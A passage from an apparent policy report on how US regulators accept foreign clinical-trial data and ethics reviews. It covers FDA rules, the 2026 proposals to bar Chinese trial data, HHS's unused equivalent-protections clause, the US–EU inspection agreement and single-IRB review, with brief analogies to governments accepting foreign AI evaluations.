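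The ICH guideline E5 allows a "bridging" study, a smaller study that connects results from one population to another. ICH's E17 covers trials that run in several regions under one protocol. In September 2024 the FDA's cancer centre issued draft guidance that made applicability to American patients and care its "paramount consideration" for such trials. The centre told sponsors to consider differences in patients, disease, health care systems, and social and cultural conditions.

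Judgements about applicability are hard to predict. In 2025 an advisory committee voted 8 to 1 against a new use of glofitamab, a lymphoma drug, after FDA staff warned that the overall result seemed to come mainly from patients in Asia. The agency rejected the application in July. That month a committee also voted against GSK's myeloma drug belantamab mafodotin, but the FDA approved it in October, even though fewer than 5% of the patients in its two main trials had enrolled in the United States.

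The FDA has also approved a drug whose application included a trial run only in China. The drug was penpulimab, a cancer treatment approved in April 2025, and the trial was in Phase 2 (a mid-stage test of whether a drug works). Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* reports that the agency inspected three investigators for that trial.

A government that receives a foreign evaluation of an AI model would likewise need to check both whether the testers reported their results honestly and whether the tests covered its languages and the ways its citizens use the model.

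### The House committee's proposal of April 2026

By 2026 China had become hard for drug companies to avoid. BioSpace reports that fewer than 8% of the world's clinical trials ran there in 2010, but that by 2020 it registered more new trials each year than the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that early-stage trials in China are three to five times faster than in the United States and cost a third to a half as much. Bollyky (2026) argued at a House hearing in July that the 2008 rule had made this growth possible. Hwang (2026) told the same hearing that early trials matter more in cancer than in most other diseases, because they often enrol patients and may be the main evidence for approval.

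Congress already had security concerns. In August 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to the FDA about American companies that ran trials with the Chinese military. The committee objected that such trials produce sensitive and proprietary data. It also objected to trials in Xinjiang, where it accuses the Party of genocide against the Uyghurs, because people there might not be able to refuse to take part. The FDA later halted new trials that sent Americans' cells to laboratories in countries it considered hostile. In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Rick Scott (2026) released a letter with a request for national security screening of some trial applications.

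On 29 April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill to fund the FDA. A passage in the accompanying report would prohibit the agency from "accepting, reviewing, or considering" data from trial sites in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in support of an investigational new drug application (IND), which a company files to begin testing a drug in people. The ban would begin a year after the bill became law. Hogan Lovells' *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data* explains that the passage does not mention applications to sell a drug, so a late-stage Chinese trial could still support one.

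The ban was in the report and not in the bill, so it would lack the force of law even if Congress passed the bill unchanged. However, *Biotech in the FY27 Appropriations Process*, by the NSCEB, a commission that advises Congress on biotechnology and security, describes report language as having the weight of law once a bill leaves committee. The law firm's reading, that the ban would lack the force of law, is safer because a committee's report is not a statute. Even so, agencies generally follow such reports because the same committee sets their budgets, according to Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

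The committee justified the ban partly on patient safety, arguing that nobody could verify how Chinese sites protected patients or whether they were free of state interference. It also raised a security concern, that trials would transfer scientific knowledge to an adversary. It was worried about competition too, noting that 48% of the novel medicines licensed worldwide in 2025 came from China, up from 5% five years earlier, and it asked the FDA to simplify early trials in the United States.

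Inspection can address only the patient-safety argument. If an FDA team visited a hospital in Shanghai and found accurate records and properly signed consent forms, China's share of new medicines would not change, so the better evidence would not satisfy a country that objects to a partner's commercial success.

The ban could also make patients less safe. The FDA's rules require an IND to summarise what earlier trials in people found, including foreign trials that bear on safety. If reviewers could not consider Chinese data, they might have to ignore a death in a Chinese trial when deciding whether to allow the same drug to be tested in American patients. Newberger and colleagues found it unclear which data would count as being "in support of" an IND, so a narrower reading might still let reviewers consider such a death.

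The House passed the bill on 4 June. In May, the Office of Rep. Auchincloss (2026) had described a narrower proposal that would require companies to collect some data in the United States but allow exceptions for trials that complied with GCP and applied to American health care. In *Proposed ban on China clinical trial data reflects deep concerns in Washington* (2026), BioCentury judged the ban unlikely to survive negotiations with the Senate.

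The Select Committee extended its inquiry that summer to whether Chinese participants had given proper consent. According to BioCentury's *Thin evidence underpins Congress' probe of China trial consent* (2026), the committee's letters to drug companies rested on thin evidence and cited ethical problems that also occur outside China.

### Three deaths and the August letter

Starting in late July, foreign news outlets reported that three patients had died in Chinese trials of gene-editing and cell therapies. One was a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, who died in August 2025 in a gene-editing trial run by the Shanghai company HuidaGene. Another was a six-year-old girl with a rare developmental disorder, whose parents had funded the study. The third was a man in his fifties with systemic sclerosis, an autoimmune disease. He died in March 2026 after receiving RiboX's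 experimental treatment, which reprograms immune cells inside the body. PharmaVoice reports that nobody publicly disclosed the deaths when they occurred.

On 20 August Representatives John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, and Ben Cline wrote to the acting FDA commissioner, complaining that the American public had "almost no visibility" into how Chinese trials work. They asked the FDA to refuse Chinese data in INDs and applications to sell drugs unless it had inspected the trial site within the previous 12 months. They also asked for a published assessment of how far American drug development depended on Chinese data.

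The FDA inspected trial sites in China 46 times between 2012 and 1 March 2023, or about four times a year. If the lawmakers' 12-month rule applied to every hospital in a trial, the sintilimab application alone would have needed 48 inspections. Without many more inspectors, the rule would have worked much like a ban.

The deaths are also weaker evidence about drug trials in general than the letter suggests. All three patients were in investigator-initiated trials, which Chinese hospitals launch for research and health authorities oversee outside the drug regulator's normal process. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese news outlet, reports that hospitals had to report such deaths to ethics committees and regulators but not to the public. RiboX said the FDA knew about the man's death because the company had included it in its IND submission. The agency reportedly cleared the treatment for American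 trials in early August.

China had tightened its rules before the reports appeared. Since 1 May, hospitals that test gene editing or cell therapies have had to register their studies and disclose information publicly or face heavy penalties. Industry insiders told Caixin Global that most advanced trials of this kind had stopped as a result, and none of the 93 studies registered by August involved gene editing. The new rules could improve transparency, but they are recent, and an American regulator would still want to see whether hospitals obey them.

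### The FDA's September statement

On 2 September the heads of the FDA's centres for drugs, biological products, medical devices and cancer published a joint editorial. They told sponsors to treat a lack of inspection access as a material factor in their plans. They warned that the agency may refuse to accept a trial's data in support of an application to sell the drug if it cannot confirm that the trial followed GCP.

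This power has been in section 312.120 since 2008. The officials promised to use it more actively, with more inspectors abroad, more checks on early trials and more training for reviewers in spotting unreliable data. They also promised to publish more about inspections and sites that refuse access. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026) lists frauds that earlier audits found, including invented participants, falsified laboratory results and hidden side effects.

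The FDA may be unable to gain access for reasons unrelated to the trial. According to Goodwin, some hosts grant access only under agreements that the FDA cannot sign, such as ones that ask its staff to endorse unrelated geopolitical principles. Even if the hosts' scientists kept flawless records, the FDA could not confirm it.

The officials named no country and wrote that their position was "not protectionism". They added that many foreign institutions produce excellent data and that the FDA relies on it. Singh, who had left the FDA, told a conference in November 2025 that companies need to run trials in several regions to enrol enough patients and to understand a drug's safety and benefits broadly. If regulators refused sound foreign data, sponsors would have to repeat trials, patients would wait longer for useful drugs, and more people would take experimental risks to answer a question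 already answered.

The officials also had other aims. In their editorial, they worried that Americans were losing the chance to join trials of new treatments. The FDA was promoting early trials at home through an initiative called Operation TrialBlazer, and had proposed halving an application fee for companies that ran an early trial in the United States. Its concern about inspection is reasonable in itself, but a Chinese company could fairly suspect that giving inspectors better access would not end the pressure.

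### A shared standard without trusted inspection

China's drug regulator belongs to ICH, and its inspectors have begun to apply the latest version of GCP, according to Fortrea's *China Enters the ICH E6(R3) Inspection Era*. The written rules for drug trials in the United States and China are closer than ever. The House committee nevertheless wanted to bar Chinese data, and its report described China's growing role in ICH as a further concern.

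Somebody still has to check that hospitals follow the standard. The FDA could use Chinese inspectors' reports only if it trusted them, and the lawmakers' central complaint is that Chinese institutions are not independent of the state. The FDA therefore depends on sending its own staff, which requires the Chinese government's cooperation. The House committee went too far when it described Chinese sites as beyond the FDA's reach, because the agency has had an office in Beijing since 2008 and inspected sites for penpulimab. But China could withdraw that access during a dispute, which makes it a poor basis for a drug programme that takes ten years.

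Governments that share a method for testing AI models could end up in the same position, because a political dispute could cut off access to the test records or the model even if nothing had gone wrong with the tests.

On 23 November the House Select Committee on the CCP's *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026) publicised an excerpt from *Prescription America*, a book that warns against dependence on Chinese medicines. The committee also argues for less reliance on China. One refusal at a military hospital does not show how often Chinese sites turn inspectors away, but section 312.120 allows the FDA to reject the data in this kind of case.

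On the same day, the House Select Committee on the CCP announced in *Select Committee Investigation* (2026) that five large American drug companies, including AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb, Lilly and Merck, had rejected future trials in Xinjiang and in Chinese military hospitals. The companies gave up little, since military hospitals make up only about 1% to 4% of the Chinese sites that run Phase 3 trials (large late-stage studies), according to Citeline's *Clinical Trials In China*. They would lose far more by leaving China's civilian hospitals, which the announcement did not cover.

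## Recognising a whole foreign system: two American attempts

The FDA judges foreign trials one at a time. A government can also examine another country's system once and then accept the work done under it, which could save a lot of checking. The United States has tried this in two areas. Since 1991, federal departments have been able to accept foreign procedures for protecting people in research, but the health department has apparently never done so. In 1998 the United States and the European Union signed an agreement to accept each other's inspections of drug factories. The agreement was largely unused until they renegotiated it in 2017, and by July 2019 it covered every EU country.

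### The equivalent-protections clause

The Common Rule is the set of federal regulations that protects people in research that American government departments fund or carry out. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the largest sponsor of this research, publishes it as 45 CFR part 46, subpart A. The FDA's section 312.120 covers trial data a company submits, whoever paid for the trial, whereas the Common Rule's reach depends on who funds the research. A Ugandan hospital that runs a trial with an HHS grant therefore has to comply with the Common Rule, and must first sign an assurance, a legal promise to do so.

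Under 45 CFR 46.101(h), a department may let a foreign institution follow its own procedures instead of the Common Rule's for research abroad, if the department head determines that those procedures give protections "at least equivalent" to the rule's. The original wording gave the example of an institution whose guidelines were consistent with the Declaration of Helsinki. Departments would normally announce each decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

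By 2001 many researchers wanted less rigid rules. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised the US president, published a report that year on trials in developing countries. In a survey for the commission, 83% of American researchers and 92% of researchers elsewhere thought American regulations should not dictate who sits on a host country's ethics committee. The Haitian researcher Jean Pape told the commission that a single project could need approval from several boards, which met on different dates, used different consent forms and set different deadlines for renewal.

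The commission also heard reasons for caution. Host-country committees raised fewer questions about studies than American boards did. One American researcher described some host-country committees as "completely rubber stamps". Some respondents thought that committees might approve a study because it brought badly needed money.

The commission therefore recommended that the government sponsor a trial in a developing country only if both a local committee and an American board had approved it. The local committee's approval would be enough on its own if the government had determined that the host country's system, or the institution's, achieved all the protections the commission considered essential. The commission proposed the same condition for data submitted to the FDA, but the FDA did not adopt it in its 2008 rule. The commission also asked the government to write criteria for these determinations,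 because none existed.

The commission's essential protections went beyond American law by including care and compensation for people injured in a trial, which the Common Rule does not require. The United States would therefore have been asking foreign systems to meet a standard that its own might not meet. According to Scientific American's *Bioethics Panel Urges Stronger Protections for Human Subjects*, a later presidential commission recommended only that the government study compensation, although almost all other developed countries provide it.

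### Why comparing whole systems proved hard

In 2002 the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for HHS, set up a working group to propose criteria for judging whether foreign procedures provide equivalent protections. HHS's *Report of the Equivalent Protections Working Group* (2003) proposed that OHRP state what protections the Common Rule provides, assess the foreign institution's procedures and compare the two sets of protections. The Secretary of HHS could then approve the foreign procedures, and the institution would sign an assurance that it would follow them.

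Stating the protections was harder than it sounds, because the Common Rule consists mostly of procedures and does not spell out what they protect people from. The group had to infer seven protections:

- standards of ethical conduct and diligence throughout the institution;
- an ethics committee with enough authority and independence;
- safeguards against biased or arbitrary decisions;
- ethics review of sufficient quality and scope;
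- closer review and oversight where the risks are higher or the participants more vulnerable;
- protection from unnecessary or unjustified risk throughout the study;
- voluntary participation, after people have received adequate information.

An institution would need all seven but could achieve each in its own way. For example, where people find it intimidating to sign a document, an institution might let its ethics committee decide when to ask for a signature. OHRP could accept this if other procedures ensured that people understood the study and joined freely. Similarly, a government would have to state what its own AI evaluation should establish before it could call a foreign one equivalent.

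The group found that the Declaration of Helsinki, E6 and the World Health Organization's guidelines for ethics committees did not fully cover the institution's own responsibilities, which the group considered the main focus of the Common Rule. An institution that followed Helsinki, which the clause gives as an example, would therefore have needed extra procedures to qualify.

Written procedures are also weak evidence of what committees do. The group decided that the clause did not require OHRP to find out whether a foreign institution's procedures worked in practice, and relied on the assurance for that. It also admitted that nobody knew how consistently American institutions applied the Common Rule, and cited studies suggesting that the rule's consent procedures did not ensure that American participants understood what they had agreed to. OHRP could compare written procedures, but it had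 no measure of American performance to use as a standard for foreign systems.

It was also unclear whose procedures OHRP should assess. The clause refers to an institution, but regional committees outside the hospitals carry out most ethics reviews in Denmark. The group kept the institution as the unit of assessment and proposed to consider the regional committee's procedures as part of it. In the Federal Register's *Protection of Human Subjects, Proposed Criteria for Determinations of Equivalent Protection* (2005), OHRP later asked for comments on another option, under which it could judge a national or international standard once and let many institutions rely on the result. That would save work, but the commission had already warned that some institutions might be unable to meet even a good national standard.

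The group feared that political and economic conditions in some countries would make it hard to hold institutions to account. It could not offer OHRP reliable guidance on these cases and suggested that the office use its discretion.

Even a finding of equivalence would have changed little for the foreign institution. The commission thought such a finding would free the institution from its assurance and end OHRP's oversight. The group disagreed, because the Public Health Service Act requires assurances and a regulation cannot override a statute. The group's legal argument is stronger, but it means a finding of equivalence would have had much less practical benefit. The group described what remained as an important symbolic gesture of respect for other countries' procedures.

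OHRP asked for comments on the proposal in 2005 without endorsing or rejecting it. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, strongly supported keeping assurances and warned that ending both assurances and American board review would essentially eliminate American oversight. It also objected that the comparison left out the extra rules for groups such as pregnant women and prisoners. The working group had argued that its fifth protection, which ties review to vulnerability, covered the principle behind those rules. That protection is a weak substitute for detailed rules, especially when the two countries might disagree about what a vulnerable person needs.

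### No determination on record

HHS reported in 2005 that no formal finding of equivalent protection had appeared in the Federal Register since the government finalised the Common Rule in June 1991. HHS confirmed in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2006) that it had made no determination and was still considering whether and how to use the clause. As of March 2026, the HHS page on equivalent protections listed only the 2003 report and the notices of 2005 and 2006. HHS would normally have published a determination, so it has almost certainly never made one, although the page does not formally confirm this.

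Other departments can decide for themselves. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which then ran American foreign aid, wrote its own policy in the 1990s. The test was whether a foreign system's protection, taken as a whole, was the same for all practical purposes. The policy also treated research that followed United Nations agencies' standards as equivalent. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission reported in 2001 that USAID had never used its whole-system test, so a simpler standard had not been enough to get whole foreign systems recognised either.

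In practice, foreign institutions promise to follow American rules. Since December 2000, they have done so through OHRP's standard form, the Federalwide Assurance, which they renew every five years. The 2017 version of HHS's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects* let a foreign institution choose from a list of standards that included E6 and the Canadian and Indian research guidelines. This choice did not amount to recognition, because HHS had already explained in 2006 that an institution had to meet every requirement of the Common Rule in HHS research, whichever standard it chose. For example, its committee had to review each study at least once a year even if the chosen standard did not require this.

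HHS updated the form in March 2026. Foreign institutions no longer have to name the standards they apply, according to HHS's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement*. Under HHS's proposed *Terms of the Federalwide Assurance for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2025), they instead promise to comply with the Common Rule, although the sentence allowing equivalent procedures remains. In the supporting statement, HHS counted 12,533 active assurances in February 2025, including both American and foreign ones, and estimated that the new form would take 20 minutes to complete.

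An assurance therefore takes much less work than comparing two systems, and HHS can insist on one because it funds the research. HHS still has to find out through its own oversight whether the foreign committee does its job well, because the assurance is only a promise.

### The agreement on drug factories

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the standard for making medicines of consistent quality. Inspectors check, for example, whether a factory prevents contamination and tests its products properly. The US–EU agreement lets each side use the other's GMP inspections. It does not cover ethics review or clinical trial inspections, which the agencies share under a separate, looser arrangement. It is still instructive because each side had to decide whether to trust a foreign public body's work in general, and because it stalled under one set of terms and succeeded under another.

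The FDA's *Revocation of Regulations Regarding the Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Reports* (2026) summarises the history of the 1998 agreement, which had general terms and separate annexes for different industries, including medicines and medical devices. The two sides would exchange factory inspection reports, and each would normally endorse the other's. The FDA wrote the main provisions into its own regulations as 21 CFR part 26.

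Before the exchange could fully begin, each side had three years to assess whether the other's regulatory systems were equivalent. The systems could differ as long as they were comparable enough for one side's inspection reports to give the other the information it needed. The FDA had not completed its assessments when the period ended in 2001, and routine acceptance of reports did not begin. The two sides never fully implemented the annex on medical devices either.

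In 2012 Congress gave the FDA the power to recognise foreign inspections. The agency had to determine that a foreign authority could carry out inspections that met American requirements. From 2014, FDA staff observed European audits in which inspectors from some countries examined another country's inspectorate. In 2017 the two sides amended the 1998 agreement through an exchange of letters.

The amended annex sets out the criteria for a capable inspectorate. The inspectorate must have the legal authority to inspect factories against a GMP standard and the power to protect the public from poor-quality medicines. It must manage conflicts of interest ethically, assess and reduce risks, and maintain oversight of the factories in its territory. It must have and use adequate resources, and its inspectors must be trained to recognise practices that could harm patients.

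The European Commission reached its conclusion about the FDA in June 2017. The FDA had to assess each EU country separately, using the European audits, samples of the inspectorates' own reports and other evidence. By the time the annex took effect on 1 November 2017, the FDA had recognised eight countries: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It added the Czech Republic, Greece, Hungary and Romania in March 2018. It recognised Slovakia, the last of the 28, on 11 July 2019.

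The annex excluded human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, as well as veterinary vaccines and other immunological products for animals. The two sides postponed a decision on human vaccines and medicines made from plasma, and the annex covered other veterinary medicines only from 2023. Each side also kept the right to inspect a factory itself and to suspend its recognition of an authority, giving its reasons in writing.

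The annex is limited to inspections, so the FDA still decides whether to approve a drug from a factory that only French inspectors have visited. It also does not apply to disputes like the one over GVK Biosciences, which concerned tests on volunteers.

### Why the FDA revoked part 26

On 19 February 2026 the FDA published a final rule revoking part 26, effective 23 March. The regulations still reflected the 1998 terms, which the 2017 annex had replaced for medicines. The section on devices was no longer needed because the FDA had other arrangements with Europe for device inspections, such as the Medical Device Single Audit Program. The general provisions had no purpose without the medicine and device sections.

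The FDA had proposed the change in September 2024 and received eight submissions. One commenter feared that ending the agreement would raise costs and reduce access to affordable medicines. The FDA replied that the agreement remained in force and that the agency was not retreating from work with foreign regulators. Another commenter asked how an international agreement could supersede a regulation that had been open to public comment. The FDA answered that the agreement was binding and that part 26 provided for changes if the parties amended or ended the agreement.

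The FDA saw no need to put the 2017 terms into new regulations. The annex had worked without them, as had later agreements with Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The UK needed its own agreement after leaving the EU, although the FDA had already judged British inspectors capable.

### Why the factory agreement worked

The agreement covered only factory inspections, whereas the seven protections in the 2003 report are much broader and some call for ethical judgement. The 1998 agreement also covered factory inspections but stalled, so a narrow scope was not enough for success.

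The 2017 annex also came with a practical method for assessing competence. Regulators now assessed whether a particular inspectorate could do a defined job, whereas under the 1998 terms they had to decide whether two regulatory systems were comparable. The FDA could judge an inspectorate from evidence of its inspectors' work, partly because European countries already had a programme for auditing one another. OHRP had no similar source of evidence about ethics committees abroad, and the working group's method relied mainly on written procedures. An AI safety institute that wanted to rely on a foreign partner could adapt most of the criteria for inspectorates, but it would also have to check whether developers gave the partner enough access to their models.

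The right to suspend recognition reduced the risk of trusting a partner, because an inspectorate's weaknesses, like the fraud at GVK, may take years to appear. The equivalent-protections clause has no procedure for withdrawing a determination. The working group thought OHRP could continue to assess an institution after recognising it, but did not say how a suspension would work. The right to suspend can explain only part of the difference, because the 1998 agreement had a suspension procedure too.

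The FDA also had more to gain than OHRP. Every European inspection it accepted freed its own inspectors to visit a factory elsewhere. OHRP would have had to make a difficult comparison, defend it against critics such as Public Citizen, and still process the same assurance as before. This difference in incentives probably mattered at least as much as the design of the two arrangements.

The partners also differed. The EU countries had established inspectorates, whereas the commission was mainly concerned with poor countries' ethics committees, some of which had no budget. OHRP could still have begun with easier cases, as the FDA did when it recognised eight countries and continued to assess the rest. The commission had named Australia, Canada, Denmark, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as countries with well-established oversight. British officials formally asked HHS for a determination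 in 2007, but four years later HHS had still not recognised any country's protections as equivalent.

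## The single-board requirement in the United States

While HHS left the equivalent-protections clause unused, it was dealing with similar duplication within the United States. A trial at 50 American hospitals could go through 50 institutional review boards (IRBs), each reading the same protocol and applying the same federal regulations. Federal funders now require hospitals to let one board review such a study for all of them. The requirement covers only American sites and does not yet apply to trials without federal funding.

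### From many reviews to one

The National Cancer Institute is one of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of HHS that funds medical research. In 2001 it set up a central board for the large, late-stage treatment trials it sponsored. Another NIH institute set up central boards for a network of neurology trials in 2011 and for StrokeNet, a network of stroke trials, in 2013. The University of Cincinnati's board reviews most StrokeNet trials, and *Ten years of Central IRB review* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes its work.

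In December 2014 NIH proposed a single board for nearly every study it funded at more than one American site. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) reports that many commenters welcomed the idea, while others, mainly universities, stressed the importance of local review and opposed making a single board a condition of funding. NIH adopted the policy in June 2016, and it took effect on 25 January 2018. In January 2017 the departments that share the Common Rule added a similar requirement to it, and institutions had to comply from 20 January 2020. The departments argued that multiple approvals often delay studies and make trials more expensive, and that they may hold back new treatments.

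Drug and device trials also come under the FDA's own rules. In December 2016 Congress told HHS to align these rules with the Common Rule as far as practicable. It also repealed a requirement that a local board review every device trial, which had prevented device trials from using a single board. The FDA proposed its own single-board rule on 28 September 2022.

| | NIH policy | Common Rule provision | FDA proposal |
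|---|---|---|---|
| Studies covered | NIH-funded studies in which several American sites follow the same protocol | Research that federal departments fund or carry out at more than one American institution | Trials of FDA-regulated products at more than one American institution |
| Status | In force since 25 January 2018 | In force since 20 January 2020 | Not in force |
| Main exceptions | Studies for which law or policy requires local review, and others that NIH approves | Studies for which law, including tribal law, requires more than one review, and types of research for which a department finds a single board unsuitable | Trials without an IND, and some lower-risk device studies |

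NIH rarely grants exceptions and does not accept cost as a reason for one. Its authority to exempt studies from the Common Rule's requirement ended with the COVID-19 public health emergency in May 2023, according to NIH's *Single IRB for Multi-Site or Cooperative Research*. A hospital may still hold its own review, but that review no longer counts towards compliance with the Common Rule.

The Common Rule and the NIH policy differ in ways that cause confusion. Suppose one hospital gives patients a drug, another only scans them and a third only analyses their blood. The Common Rule may treat this as one cooperative study that needs a single board, while the NIH policy may not apply because the three hospitals are not following the same protocol. HHS has published draft guidance on the Common Rule's single-board requirement for public comment.

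### Only the American part of a study

Both requirements cover only the part of a study that takes place in the United States. If NIH paid for a tuberculosis trial at 20 American and five South African hospitals, one board would review it for the American hospitals, but South African committees would still carry out their own reviews. The requirements therefore do not reduce duplication between countries.

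American boards can still rely on foreign ones by choice. SMART IRB, the most widely available agreement for this purpose, is open to institutions abroad that want to review for American members or rely on them. It does not address foreign law, however, and members cannot use it where the law requires local review.

### A reliance arrangement, step by step

*The SMART IRB platform* (Cobb, Witte and colleagues, 2019) describes the agreement, which NIH funded and launched in 2016 to prepare for the new policy. To join, a hospital needs a Federalwide Assurance, the promise to follow federal rules that HHS also requires of foreign institutions. If it has its own board, it must also have assessed the quality of its system for protecting participants within the past five years, or have begun to do so. This condition is meant to build trust between hospitals that may review for one another, but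 it is a fairly weak check because a hospital can do the assessment itself instead of using an outside accreditor.

The federal department that pays for a study can name the reviewing board, or the lead institution can propose one for the department to accept. The hospitals then record which board will review the study and which institutions will rely on it, without having to negotiate a new contract.

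Each relying hospital tells the board about state laws and hospital policies that affect the study, and about any financial conflicts of interest its researchers have. It also fills in the local parts of the consent form, such as whom to call with a complaint and who pays for treatment if the research injures a participant. The board must consider this information. It can impose stricter conditions on a researcher with a conflict of interest, but it cannot change the hospital's plan for managing the conflict without the hospital's agreement.

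The reviewing board decides whether the study may go ahead. For StrokeNet trials with more than minimal risk, the full board meets to examine the protocol and a model consent form. Each hospital then needs the board's approval to take part, usually through a quicker procedure without a full meeting. The same board reviews later changes to the protocol and checks the study periodically until it closes.

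Once the trial starts, the hospital must tell the board about unexpected problems and possible rule violations. The board judges how serious they are and informs the hospital and the researchers. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the board also reports to federal agencies and sponsors. It normally gives the hospital at least five business days to comment on a draft report but does not have to accept the comments. A hospital that disagrees can send the agencies its own report, with a copy to the board.

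The hospital gives up the ethics decision but remains responsible for protecting participants at its site and for obeying the law. The agreement's default terms require every member to carry enough insurance for its research. Institutions differed over indemnity (whether one would cover another's losses), and in 2019 a working group was still drafting a common agreement on it. If a doctor commits misconduct, the board can act on the study, but only the hospital can act against the doctor.

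### 1,225 agreements or 50 signatures

If 50 institutions want to be able to review for one another and each pair signs its own agreement, they need 50 × 49 ÷ 2, or 1,225 agreements. With a master agreement, each institution signs one document, so 50 signatures are enough. SMART IRB had more than 580 members by May 2019 and now has more than 1,300, according to Linke and colleagues. That many institutions would need more than 844,000 two-party agreements to cover every pair.

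A master agreement saves much less work for any one trial. If a single board reviews for 50 hospitals, including its own, 49 two-party agreements are enough. A master agreement is most useful when different boards lead different trials, because the hospitals don't need new agreements each time. Ten national AI institutes would need only 45 two-party agreements, so drafting them would be less of a burden than it is for hospitals.

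StrokeNet still had much administrative work to do after institutions had agreed on a text. In 2014 its 25 regional centres signed the network's original agreement in a median of 30 days, and the first 161 hospitals took a median of 27. When the network decided in 2022 to move to SMART IRB where it could, it had to contact 371 sites. Although 247 of them had already joined SMART IRB, sites took more than 100 days on average to approve their new arrangements. Linke and colleagues think the sites felt no urgency because the old agreements had not yet expired. Many of the listed contacts were also out of date.

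Of the 371 sites, 211 chose SMART IRB and 43 were unwilling or unable to join. The other 117 did not renew, mostly because they were not in any StrokeNet trial. Cincinnati gave the 43 an agreement that asked for copies of their research policies instead of requiring a quality assessment, since some hospitals had never had one. The network kept these hospitals by accepting weaker evidence about them, and the people running any recognition scheme may be tempted to do the same if they want more members.

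### Time and cost

A trial of two influenza vaccines in people with heart disease included a pilot of single review. *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* reports on 13 sites that agreed to cede their review through SMART IRB in the trial's first year. These sites took an average of 81 days to gain approval, compared with 121 days at the one site that kept its own review and a published average of 103 days for academic medical centres.

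There was no control group, and one slow office could explain the whole 40-day difference from the comparison site. The 13 sites had also volunteered. The ceding sites enrolled their first patient after 126 days, compared with 149 at the comparison site, so their lead shrank from 40 days at approval to 23 at first enrollment. Other steps may have used up part of the time saved, but one comparison site is not enough to establish that either. Costs were higher than the estimates for local review, and 47% of the people surveyed were satisfied or very satisfied with the arrangement.

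*Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*, a case study of a children's device trial, suggests that a single board can be slow to give its first approval. The first hospital waited 11 months for the reviewing board's approval, while later hospitals waited about one month on average. For comparison, the case study gives an average of about two months for board approval of industry-associated studies at academic centres. It also cites a retrospective analysis by Abbott and colleagues, in which reviewing boards took only 20% as long as local boards to decide on industry-sponsored trials. Every hospital has to wait for a single board's first approval, whereas local boards can work in parallel, though they might also have been slow to approve this device.

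One consortium looked for trials that a member had already approved, so that other members could rely on that review. Its poster for PRIMR, an American association for people who work in research ethics, reports that approving the reliance took an average of 11.6 calendar days in 13 cases. This figure excludes the time the first board spent on its review.

A single board also moves costs from many hospitals to one institution and the research team. The University of Cincinnati needed a full-time liaison between its board and StrokeNet's coordinating centre, and the network's grant pays for the post. NIH accepted that reviewing for many sites goes beyond a board's ordinary work, so individual StrokeNet studies now budget for it. The university also struggled to hire staff quickly, and in 2020 the network added an independent board for some trials. Linke and colleagues acknowledge that their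 board may take longer to approve a protocol than independent boards do.

The studies make it likely that a single board speeds up approval for hospitals that join after the first, but they are too small to show how much time a typical trial saves. The evidence on cost is even weaker. In 2022 the FDA estimated that its proposed rule would produce net savings of between $87 million and $882 million a year, a tenfold range that shows the agency was also very uncertain.

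### Why hospitals still review

In March 2022 the leaders of SMART IRB held a workshop on why the system was still causing trouble, with 63 invited participants from 47 institutions, including research hospitals, funders, regulators and independent boards. Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, report that most relying hospitals still asked their researchers to submit each study for internal review. Some checked only a few administrative points, while others carried out essentially a second full review. A workshop cannot measure how common this is, but the organisers had good reason to want the system to look successful, which makes their criticisms more credible.

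Hospitals looked at the studies partly because they needed to know who was doing research on their premises and whether the pharmacy and nurses could support it. Other committees, such as those for radiation safety, often used the same computer system as the ethics board, which made it hard to separate the reviews. Most importantly, the revised Common Rule states that each institution remains responsible for the welfare of the people it studies, even after another board has approved the research. A hospital that will share the blame for a mistake has a reason to check the decision again. A government that accepted a foreign AI evaluation would also have to answer to its own citizens if the model caused harm.

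The new system also created work for researchers. The lead investigator's team often had to pass questions and documents between the board and dozens of hospitals, with no extra staff or training. Boards also had different rules. One might require a child's agreement from age 12 and another from 13, and deadlines for reporting problems varied. A doctor who obeyed the reviewing board could break their own hospital's policy. Local boards usually approved minimal-risk studies within two weeks, so participants thought a single board could mean more work for these studies than separate reviews.

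Critics reasonably argue that one bureaucracy may have replaced another. SMART IRB set up a committee to write common procedures, but Green and colleagues found institutions reluctant to adopt them. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*, a paper about a web platform for managing these arrangements, similarly concludes that the mandate and the common agreement are necessary but not sufficient.

StrokeNet has reduced some of the extra work. Its project managers enter documents into the Cincinnati board's system, so doctors elsewhere do not have to learn it. The board also stopped reviewing most staff changes at the hospitals. In a sample of ten sites from one trial, such changes had accounted for 29 of 48 modifications. The network sent hospitals a memorandum explaining that their boards should not repeat the full regulatory review. These solutions rely on a permanent network with paid coordinators,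 which a researcher running a single trial does not have. In the Trial Innovation Network, another NIH programme, teams found the process easier after their first time, according to *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*.

### The loss of local knowledge

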